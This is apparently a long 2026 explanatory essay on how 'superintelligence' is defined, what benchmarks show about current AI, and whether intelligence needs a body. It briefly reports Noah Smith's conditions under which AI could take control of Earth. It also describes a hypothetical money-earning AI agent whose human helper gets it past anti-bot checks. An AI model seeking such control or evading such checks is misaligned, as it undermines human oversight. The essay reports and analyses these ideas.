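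The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted that demand in a March draft bill that would have halted the construction of new AI data centres. By September, Sanders was proposing a permanent ban with a lower threshold, which replaced "significantly outperform all humans" with "exceeds human" and "essentially all" with "most". Someone could sign the Statement and consistently oppose the ban because they think a system slightly better than people in 60% of domains should be legal. The Statement's definition is much closer to Bostrom's than the ban's is, and neither the Statement nor Bostrom mentions physical skill in defining the term.

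### What companies mean by it

OpenAI's usage has been fairly close to the research sense. *Governance of Superintelligence*, a 2023 post by its leaders, used the word for future systems dramatically more capable than AGI. The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is similar to the bill's cognition test, so the Sanders and Casar bill might ban as superintelligence a system that OpenAI would call AGI. If the charter's "work" includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing, OpenAI's AGI would be harder to reach in one respect than a purely cognitive superintelligence, because it would also need physical skills.

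Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, uses the word for something more like a very good assistant. His 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* describes AI that knows its user well and helps them pursue their own goals, make things and be a better friend. He claims that rivals, by contrast, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. "Personal" therefore describes who would control the technology. The letter doesn't specify how much better than people AI would have to be to count as superintelligence, or at which tasks.

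Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called for "humanist superintelligence" in a November 2025 essay. He means very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits they set. He expects it to tend to specialise in domains such as medicine, rather than be unbounded and highly autonomous. In Bostrom's terms, a system that excelled only at medicine would be a "medical superintelligence", not a general one. Suleyman's description also includes good behaviour, whereas research definitions usually leave a system's aims open.

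Companies have started to follow the government's usage. On the day Trump signed his order, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord covers controls and audits for "frontier models", so signing it doesn't amount to claiming that those models are superintelligent. At a recent White House event, Elon Musk corrected himself mid-speech to say "SI" instead of "AI".

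The table applies these definitions to one imaginary model, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It is slightly better than the best human in 60 of 100 cognitive domains and worse than an ordinary professional in the other 40. It has no robots and no realistic way to disempower humanity.

| Definition | What it would call the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Super Intelligence | All AI counts |
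| Ban bill, cognition test | Artificial superintelligence | It exceeds humans in most domains |
| Ban bill, disempowerment test | Not superintelligence | It lacks the necessary capabilities |
| Ban bill, computing threshold | Advanced AI | Its training took more than 10^25 operations |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not superintelligence | Its lead is small and covers only 60 domains |
| OpenAI | Possibly AGI | The answer depends on how much valuable work falls within the 60 domains |
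| Meta | Unclear | Zuckerberg gives no threshold |
| Microsoft | Possibly a "medical superintelligence" | Medicine would have to be among the 60 domains, and people would have to stay in control |
| Bostrom | Not superintelligence | It doesn't greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains |

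## Is any system of 2026 already superintelligent?

By late 2026, AI systems had beaten ordinary people at unfamiliar puzzle games and settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. But nobody has published a test in which one system greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains. So no system is known to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though some writers think the word fits anyway.

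### The case that it is already here

In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion, March 2026), the economist Noah Smith argues that AI systems are already superintelligent. He points out that people a century ago would probably have counted fast calculation and memorization as intelligence. Once computers could do both, we reserved the word for what they still couldn't do, such as using language. Language models then added these skills, at roughly human level, to machines that already had superhuman speed and memory. The resulting systems can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be experts in every subject at once, which no human can do.

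Smith accepts that these systems are jagged, but says humans are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart better than he can. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent, and these weaknesses didn't stop humans from dominating those species. He also suspects that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at some things, such as recommending films, because people may already be close to the best possible performance.

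The usual reply is that superintelligence has to be general. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". Smith's case is harder to dismiss than one made for a chess program, since language models work in many domains and Bostrom's "virtually all" allows some exceptions. The dispute is about how serious the remaining gaps are.

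Smith himself names some large gaps in current AI. He thinks AI could take control of Earth if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, highly capable robots and full automation of the industry that produces AI. Robots are physical, but long-term memory is cognitive. People manage well with a worse working memory than a chimpanzee's, but a machine that loses track of a project after a week has a much more serious handicap.

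A commenter on Noahpinion raised a related objection, asking why a scientist who had spent months on a project with AI was still working at all if the AI was superintelligent. This is an informal version of the "human obsolescence" test. Smith returned to the puzzle in a later essay, noting that AI hasn't disrupted employment much and that productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. Slow adoption and limited ability could explain these observations equally well, so they don't settle the question.

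Tests of the systems themselves are more informative, but what they show depends on what they compare. A system could be superhuman on a benchmark but not in a profession, or outperform every individual in a profession but not match a large group of experts.

### Two scores on one test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

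The harnesses differ in how much information the model can keep as it plays. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used a feature that condenses long conversations. When ARC Prize ran Astra at a low reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness.

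The Standard score is better for ranking models, because they all play under the same conditions. The higher score seems closer to a fair comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra clearly beat ordinary players, but ARC Prize hadn't selected them for skill at puzzles, and Level 5 on Morris and colleagues' scale requires beating everyone. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack.

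### Mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The corrected version of June 2026 has 43 problems, and the main score covers only the private ones, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Two are public, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 out of 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the test, meaning its score is too close to the maximum for the test to show much further progress. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38% on the original version.

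OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This could have given its models an unfair advantage, but results from earlier models show little sign of one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had not seen.

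A model can answer a problem correctly without using the mathematics the problem's author had in mind. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, says in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that a model's solutions to them were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another author suspects that models fail on his problem because they rely on a reasonable-sounding assumption without checking it.

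Specialists had already solved these problems, so even a perfect score cannot show that a machine goes beyond human mathematics. It could still show unusual breadth, because few mathematicians, if any, could do so well across so many specialities. But a fair test would have to give mathematicians the same tools and enough time.

### Mathematics without known answers

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures from a catalogue of the hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the catalogue, chose the conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with 72 hours, $300 of computing and no internet access. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

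Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra's prices were about twice what the researchers had assumed, so its attempts had run over budget. After recalculating the costs, the researchers excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

The excluded solution disproved the conjecture in the catalogue's first problem, which dates from 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. When a set of n numbers starts at 1 and doubles each time, its largest number is half of 2^n. Better choices of numbers had brought this down to about 22% of 2^n, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never go below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it can go below any such fraction if the set is large enough.

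With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that such breakthroughs are "real but still fairly uncommon".

The failures are the most useful part of this experiment, because companies rarely publish theirs. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but leave out failed attempts, costs and the amount of human guidance. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many, so readers can't tell whether it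 succeeded in ten of 12 attempts or ten of 1,000.

The scores probably understate mathematical ability because the proofs had to be written in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of another of Erdős's conjectures in May took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The First Proof project avoids this problem by asking human referees to grade ordinary written proofs. Its ten problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the answers. On seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade.

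### Hundreds of manuscripts

The figure of two in 68 was soon out of date as a guide to what AI can do without a fixed budget. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 proofs from an unreleased model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, and that OpenAI's release solved many of them at once.

Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. These are very unlikely to contain logical errors, though someone still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the original question. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain mistakes. Even a correct proof may add little to mathematics if it only rearranges known techniques, and experts need time to judge that. Bloom says mathematicians have not yet properly digested even Astra's five solutions.

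Some bigger claims need the same caution. Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a claimed Lean proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had not yet assessed the proof.

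There is already enough evidence to say that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But mathematicians also have to decide what to work on, and Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark supplies the statements to be proved. They quote Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, an intermediate result, is often much harder than proving it.

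### Whole jobs

In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The two models in the title, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released that month, ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability. One research institute is a small sample, and its standards may be unusually high. Still, a system that is superhuman in a profession should easily meet an employer's ordinary standard.

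Other tests of professional work mostly rank models against each other. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new Astra passed a legal benchmark at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. That comparison doesn't show whether either model is better than a lawyer. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so an employer would need somebody to check every figure.

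The newest models are also still jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, biology and chip design, but calls it bad at software engineering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers, but that score was only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". That seems a better description than superintelligence.

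Computer security may be the profession where AI comes closest to being superhuman. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Nobody knows how many a team of human experts would have found with the same budget. The job also includes deciding which flaws matter and persuading colleagues to fix them.

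### When the tasks run out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore means tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

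METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using then. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. If it solves most of the longest ones, they learn only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. Adding tasks that take weeks is expensive because skilled people have to complete them too. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

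Even the shorter time horizons are easy to misread. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of rapid doublings may partly reflect how little difficulty increases over part of the scale.

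A 50% success rate is also far too low for most jobs. A model with a one-day horizon would complete five independent one-day tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than the benchmark suggests. At an 80% success rate, he says, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, which a computer can grade. His explanation is plausible and fits Epoch's experience with its own work.

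### Against a whole field

Nobody has tested a system against tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. The closest evidence comes from individual problems. Astra took 27 hours to disprove a 1931 conjecture by Erdős that mathematicians had failed to settle for 95 years. It did better than the entire field on that question, although the field had never put thousands of people to work on it full time. Astra failed to solve most of the other conjectures on the list.

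Some software projects done by AI now look like the work of a team. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. No human team attempted the same project for comparison. Large groups of programmers have built much better operating systems than this prototype, so the result is far from beating such a group at its best.

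These achievements are mostly in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check whether an answer works. A system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that passes. This is much harder with a legal strategy or a theory of history, where even experts may disagree about which attempt was best.

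## What separates cognitive from physical superintelligence?

AI's best results so far are in tasks whose finished product is information, such as a mathematical proof, which is complete once it is correctly written down. In a physical task, a correct plan is only a small part of the work. A plumber who has written a correct repair plan still has to fix the leaking pipe.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) illustrates the gap with the example of picking up a glass. An AI system may correctly explain how to do it and still be unable to estimate the glass's weight, get a stable grip, notice it starting to slip or adjust its hold.

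### One job in six parts

Suppose fixing the leak under the kitchen sink requires a new length of pipe. The job has roughly six parts, and more intelligence helps with each to a different degree.

| Part of the job | What more intelligence improves | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Ranking the likely causes | Evidence that appears only when someone touches or tests the pipe |
| Planning | Choosing the method and the order of steps | Very little, given accurate facts about the kitchen |
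| Perception | Interpreting images, sounds and forces | A camera behind the cabinet, or a sense of touch |
| Movement | Deciding how hard to turn and when to stop | An arm that is strong enough and fits the space |
| Tools and materials | Choosing them, or improvising | A wrench, a pipe and the money to buy them |
| Waiting | Picking a method that involves less of it | Cement that sets faster |

Planning is the only part that depends almost entirely on information. In diagnosis, some of the evidence doesn't exist until someone acts. *Physical AI* gives the example of a drawer that won't open. It might be latched, jammed or badly gripped, and the lack of movement doesn't reveal which, though a careful tug might. A more intelligent system would choose better tests and need fewer of them, but something would still have to carry them out.

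Physical mistakes are also harder to undo, because nobody can restore a sheared-off nut the way they can restart a simulated robot from a saved state.

Perception and movement each depend on both hardware and skill. Letting a person operate a robot by remote control is one way to tell which is lacking. If the person can use the robot's hand to replace a pipe but the robot's own software can't, the software lacks skill. If the person fails too, the hand, its sensors or the remote link may be at fault. Deciding how to move is therefore a form of information processing that a more intelligent system could do better, although it has proved surprisingly hard to automate, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

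Faster thinking might speed up physical work only slightly, as an example with invented times shows. Suppose a plumber spends 20 minutes on diagnosis and planning, 40 minutes working with tools, an hour fetching a part and an hour waiting for the cement on the new joint to set. A machine that did all the thinking instantly, but was otherwise no faster, would cut the job from 180 minutes to 160. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general limit. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the total time, unlimited thinking speed can make the job at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Here p is 1/9, so the job can be at most 1.125 times as fast.

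Better decisions can save much more time than faster ones. If the machine chooses a suitable compression fitting already in the van, it avoids both the trip and the wait, because that kind of joint seals when tightened. The job then takes 40 minutes. But a good human plumber would choose the same fitting and finish in an hour, so a superintelligence would save only 20 minutes. To save more, it would also need to do the handwork faster.

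### Three kinds of physical superiority

A machine could outdo people at physical work in at least three ways, and "physical superintelligence" could refer to any of them.

A physical superintelligence could have superhuman motor skill, meaning that it controls some movement or process faster or more precisely than any person. Narrow systems already do this. *Physical AI* describes an AI controller that shapes the hot plasma inside a tokamak, an experimental fusion device, by adjusting its magnets. Plasma changes far too quickly for a human operator to do this by hand, but the controller can't do other physical tasks, such as tightening a nut. An AI can also act on the world without a robot-like body, as this controller does through the tokamak's own sensors and magnets.

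A machine could instead have general competence, the ability to cope with physical tasks it has never met, such as a repair in a strange kitchen with badly fitted cabinets. The number of tasks a robot can do is a poor measure of this. *Physical AI* points out that a robot may perform many differently named tasks with one grip and one movement, yet need a new way of controlling its hand when a surface is slightly more slippery. How quickly a robot learns also matters. If two robots both reached a 90% success rate at a new repair, one after five attempts and the other after 5,000, the first would be much more useful in the next kitchen.

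The third possibility is command of large productive capacity, such as fleets of robots, factories and power stations. Quantity can matter more than skill. A million robots that each work at half a plumber's speed do the work of 500,000 plumbers, far more than one robot that works ten times as fast as a plumber. The individual machines can be very limited. *Physical AI* describes an experiment with simple robotic "particles" that cannot travel alone but move as a loosely connected group when a shared signal coordinates their oscillations.

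A system could have any one of these without the others:

| Imaginary or real system | Superhuman motor skill | Superhuman general competence | Large productive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tokamak controller | Yes, for one process | No | No |
| One robot that solves unfamiliar repairs better than any tradesperson, but moves at human speed | No | Yes | No |
| A program that runs thousands of factories full of slow, single-purpose machines | No | No | Yes |

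The factory program might produce more than any human workforce and still get stuck when a part arrived in a new shape. The versatile robot would handle the new part easily, but it could only be in one place at a time. Someone who needed a leak fixed at home would prefer the robot, but a defence ministry would probably worry more about the factories.

### Where definitions put the body

Definitions of advanced AI often leave out physical ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does so deliberately. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and gives ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and mathematics, a weight of 10% each. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%. The list excludes motor skills and touch because the researchers are interested in the mind and not in "the quality of its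 actuators or sensors", so a system could score 100% without being able to handle objects.

That reason justifies ignoring a weak motor, but it is less convincing for motor skill. If a person can do more than the software with the same robotic hand, the difference lies in how the hand is controlled. The boundary is also somewhat inconsistent, because Hendrycks and colleagues exclude control of a hand but include vision, hearing, reaction time and the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse. This may be a sensible boundary for tests of software on a screen, but it doesn't show that the excluded skills involve no thought.

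Genewein and colleagues are less clear about whether ASI must have physical abilities. Their standard for AGI refers to "cognitive" tasks, but they drop that word when they define ASI, which must be superhuman across virtually all "tasks and domains of human interest and activity". That wording covers physical work such as plumbing. Yet in a footnote they place predictions about robotics outside the paper's scope, along with the interfaces through which AI will act on the world. They also write that an AI's speed at taking in and producing information will lead to faster interaction with the world only "if coupled with suitable sensors and actuators". They probably have a cognitive system in mind and treat its body as a separate question.

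If they did mean to include physical work, beating tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time would require productive capacity as well as skill. If 20,000 people could build a railway in ten years, the ASI would need about 200,000 robots working at human speed to build it in one, unless it found a method that took much less labour. A brilliant design would help, but an ASI with a single robot would almost certainly fail.

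*Physical AI* defines physical ability separately, using the term "Physical AGI" for a system that would combine broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable physical action, and would solve unfamiliar problems in many domains about as well as capable humans. The Shanghai team describes such a system's competence along four dimensions. Breadth is the range of conditions it can handle, and depth is how well it performs within that range. Plasticity is how efficiently it learns something new, and continuity is whether the learning lasts. A robot that works out how to free a stuck valve but forgets the method by its next visit has some plasticity and no continuity.

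These dimensions mostly describe general competence and don't require a large fleet. Physical AGI is compared with capable humans, so it is a counterpart of AGI and well short of superintelligence.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Separating the two kinds of superintelligence assumes that a machine can think extremely well without a body. Some researchers doubt this. If they are right, a purely cognitive superintelligence may be impossible, and progress towards any kind of ASI would depend on progress in robotics. *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn from simulators, calls robotics an essential part of the path to general intelligence.

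The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an influential case for starting with bodies. Many AI researchers of the time wanted a machine to build a detailed internal description of its surroundings, plan with it and then act. In papers such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks, then at MIT, instead proposed a "subsumption architecture", in which simple layers of control run side by side and link sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) reports that a series of these robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices. *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) says the approach has more in common with biological systems than with what people usually call AI.

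The robots showed that useful behaviour doesn't always need a complete model of the world. But *Physical AI* notes that this doesn't establish that a system can plan far ahead, or reason about absent things, without some internal record. Even ordering a new pipe, for example, requires keeping track of a pipe that isn't there yet.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. Researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments can use operating systems and databases, where experiments require less money and expertise. Many of today's AI agents work in such environments, using files, code and websites. Brooks still defends embodied intelligence, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes him saying that the term "Embodied AI" is "having its moment in the sun".

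The philosophical version of the argument is about meaning. A dictionary defines words with other words, so someone who knew no Chinese could not learn the language from a Chinese-only dictionary. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Supporters of embodied cognition try to explain meaning through sensing and moving. They think people understand "heavy" partly through the effort of lifting things.

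Animal experiments offer some support. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put kittens in pairs, letting one walk while an apparatus carried the other along a matching path. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked learned normally to guide their movements by sight. This is good evidence that acting matters for learning to move, but much weaker evidence about whether a system needs to move to do abstract work such as proving theorems.

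*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that human abilities are evolutionarily continuous with those of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees. But these agents also all need food, and that doesn't make eating necessary for intelligence. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that humans are the only general intelligence available to study, so researchers have to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have.

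The answer also depends on how intelligence is defined. *NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests a broad definition, adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, which makes a body close to necessary. The paper also suggests that embodiment may take AI from "simulated" general intelligence to the "actual" kind. The distinction is clear for physical tasks, since simulating a repair does not fix a leaking pipe, but a proof can be valid even if the system that produced it was only simulating thought.

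In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) make the narrower claim that humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, need invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, together with language. They attribute the current limitations of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. Since then, AI systems without bodies have settled conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, which counts somewhat against this view. But people chose those conjectures, and proving or refuting one is a smaller feat than inventing a new theory of physics.

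Ma and Narayanan (2026) give the most direct reply in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They accept that symbols need grounding, a consistent connection to something outside the symbols, but argue that a digital environment can provide it. A program that edits a file, runs the code and receives an error message is learning what its actions do, much as a child learns by dropping a spoon. They define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience, and argue that an agent without a body could have all four.

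Their evidence includes programs that learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level, predict protein structures and discover new algorithms. These programs show that abstract skill does not always require a body. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each one is narrow. Language models are far broader, but they learned from text written by people with bodies, so a supporter of embodied cognition could say that they borrowed their grounding from us. That may be true, but in practice borrowed grounding has been enough for research-level mathematics.

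Ma and Narayanan illustrate what a bodiless intelligence might look like by imagining a language model that must earn a set sum by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small software tools online, compares what each activity earns and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past checks meant to block bots, but contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably arise first through embodiment, because the real world's complexity is hard to simulate. So far, the opposite seems to be happening, as the broadest AI systems are language models that work mostly without bodies.

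### Bennett's "computational dualism"

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to the very idea of intelligent software. Descartes treated mind and body as separate substances, and Bennett thinks AI theorists make a similar mistake with software and hardware. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same string of bits could produce different behaviour on a different machine. Claims about what a software superintelligence would do are therefore incomplete unless they specify the rest of the system. Bennett proposes treating cognition as part of the environment, and concludes that AGI will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

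This resembles the problem with Legg and Hutter's measure, where changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed a mild practical version of the problem, since they depended heavily on the harness. Bennett's argument seriously challenges theories that rank programs in the abstract. It has less force against measured results, because a test score already reflects the particular chips and connecting software. A data centre full of chips would also meet the need for hardware without having hands.

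Ma and Narayanan reply to the related claim that computers are already embodied. They say that computers are Turing machines, an idealised model of computation, so their physical form doesn't influence what they compute. That seems right for a proof, because a slow computer and a fast one can reach the same answer. It is less helpful for physical work, where success also depends on how long the answer takes. For example, a robot that correctly detects a slipping glass one second too late will still drop it.

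Ma and Narayanan also allow that a system may need a body to acquire physical intuition, but they say it can be intelligent without any. The possible need for a body matters more for superintelligence than for intelligence in general, because a superintelligence has to excel in virtually all domains. A system with no feel for weight or friction might surpass everyone at number theory and still design taps that are awkward to fit. *Physical AI* notes that models can learn useful regularities about the physical world from descriptions, images, videos and simulations. It is still unresolved whether that knowledge is reliable enough to act on when the objects and conditions change.

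## Why is physical skill harder to automate than reasoning?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

### The evolutionary explanation

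Moravec explained the difference by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, which gave natural selection time to refine these abilities, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Walking across a room feels easier than long division because our brains are much better at it. How hard a skill feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to build into a machine.

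Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that how long ago a skill evolved can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction if it is to be hard to automate. Avoiding falls from trees helps an animal a lot, whereas communicating well helps it little if the rest of its species communicates badly.

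The human genome is too small to store finished skills. It holds less than a gigabyte of information, while Erdil estimates that describing every connection in one brain would take about 100 terabytes. He concludes that genes mostly specify the brain's layout and how it learns. On this view, children become dexterous within a few years because they inherit an excellent learning method, which engineers have yet to match.

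Erdil also suggests that physical skills look easy because we tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outperform everyone else. Mathematicians differ enormously in what they can prove, but almost anyone can pick up a cup. He predicted that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of research before plumbing, surgery or car repair, and events since 2024 are consistent with that.

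The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, doubts that there is a general pattern to explain. He says nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but AI researchers seldom discuss such cases and concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Suppose there were 100 tasks in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Human and machine difficulty would be unrelated, but someone who looked only at the two groups where they differ would see a perfect inverse relationship.

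Narayanan is right that Moravec's paradox is not a law, and it is a poor basis for forecasts. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for computers until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough. Narayanan also argues that AI reasons well mainly in closed domains with clear rules. AI's recent results in mathematics go beyond what this would suggest. However, a computer can check a formal proof, which fits his idea that feedback is what matters.

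His criticism doesn't explain why plumbing is harder to automate than planning a plumbing job. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models for robots, attributes the difference to missing data. (The company is separate from the Shanghai team that wrote *Physical AI*.) The web contains vast amounts of written reasoning, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everybody can already do it and nobody can put the skill into words.

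### From camera images to movement

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images, and train it further on robot data.

Suppose a robot is told to "pick up the wrench". Its cameras, often including one near the gripper, take pictures, and sensors report the angle of each joint. The network turns the pictures, words and angles into lists of numbers and combines them, so that "wrench" is linked to the right part of the image. It then outputs an "action chunk", a short sequence of movement commands. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, each command needs seven numbers. At 50 commands a second, a one-second chunk contains 350 numbers.

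Some models produce these numbers much as a language model produces words. They divide each joint's range into, say, 256 positions and predict one position at a time. Others start with random numbers and refine the entire chunk over several passes, which tends to give smoother movements.

Simpler and much faster software then adjusts the motors to follow the commands. The robot may carry out the whole chunk before the model processes new images, or it may replace the chunk after a fraction of a second, repeating the cycle several times a second. If the wrench rolls away, the next images show its new position, and the model can direct the robot there in the next chunk.

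### How the model learns to move

Most training starts with demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each image is close to the person's command.

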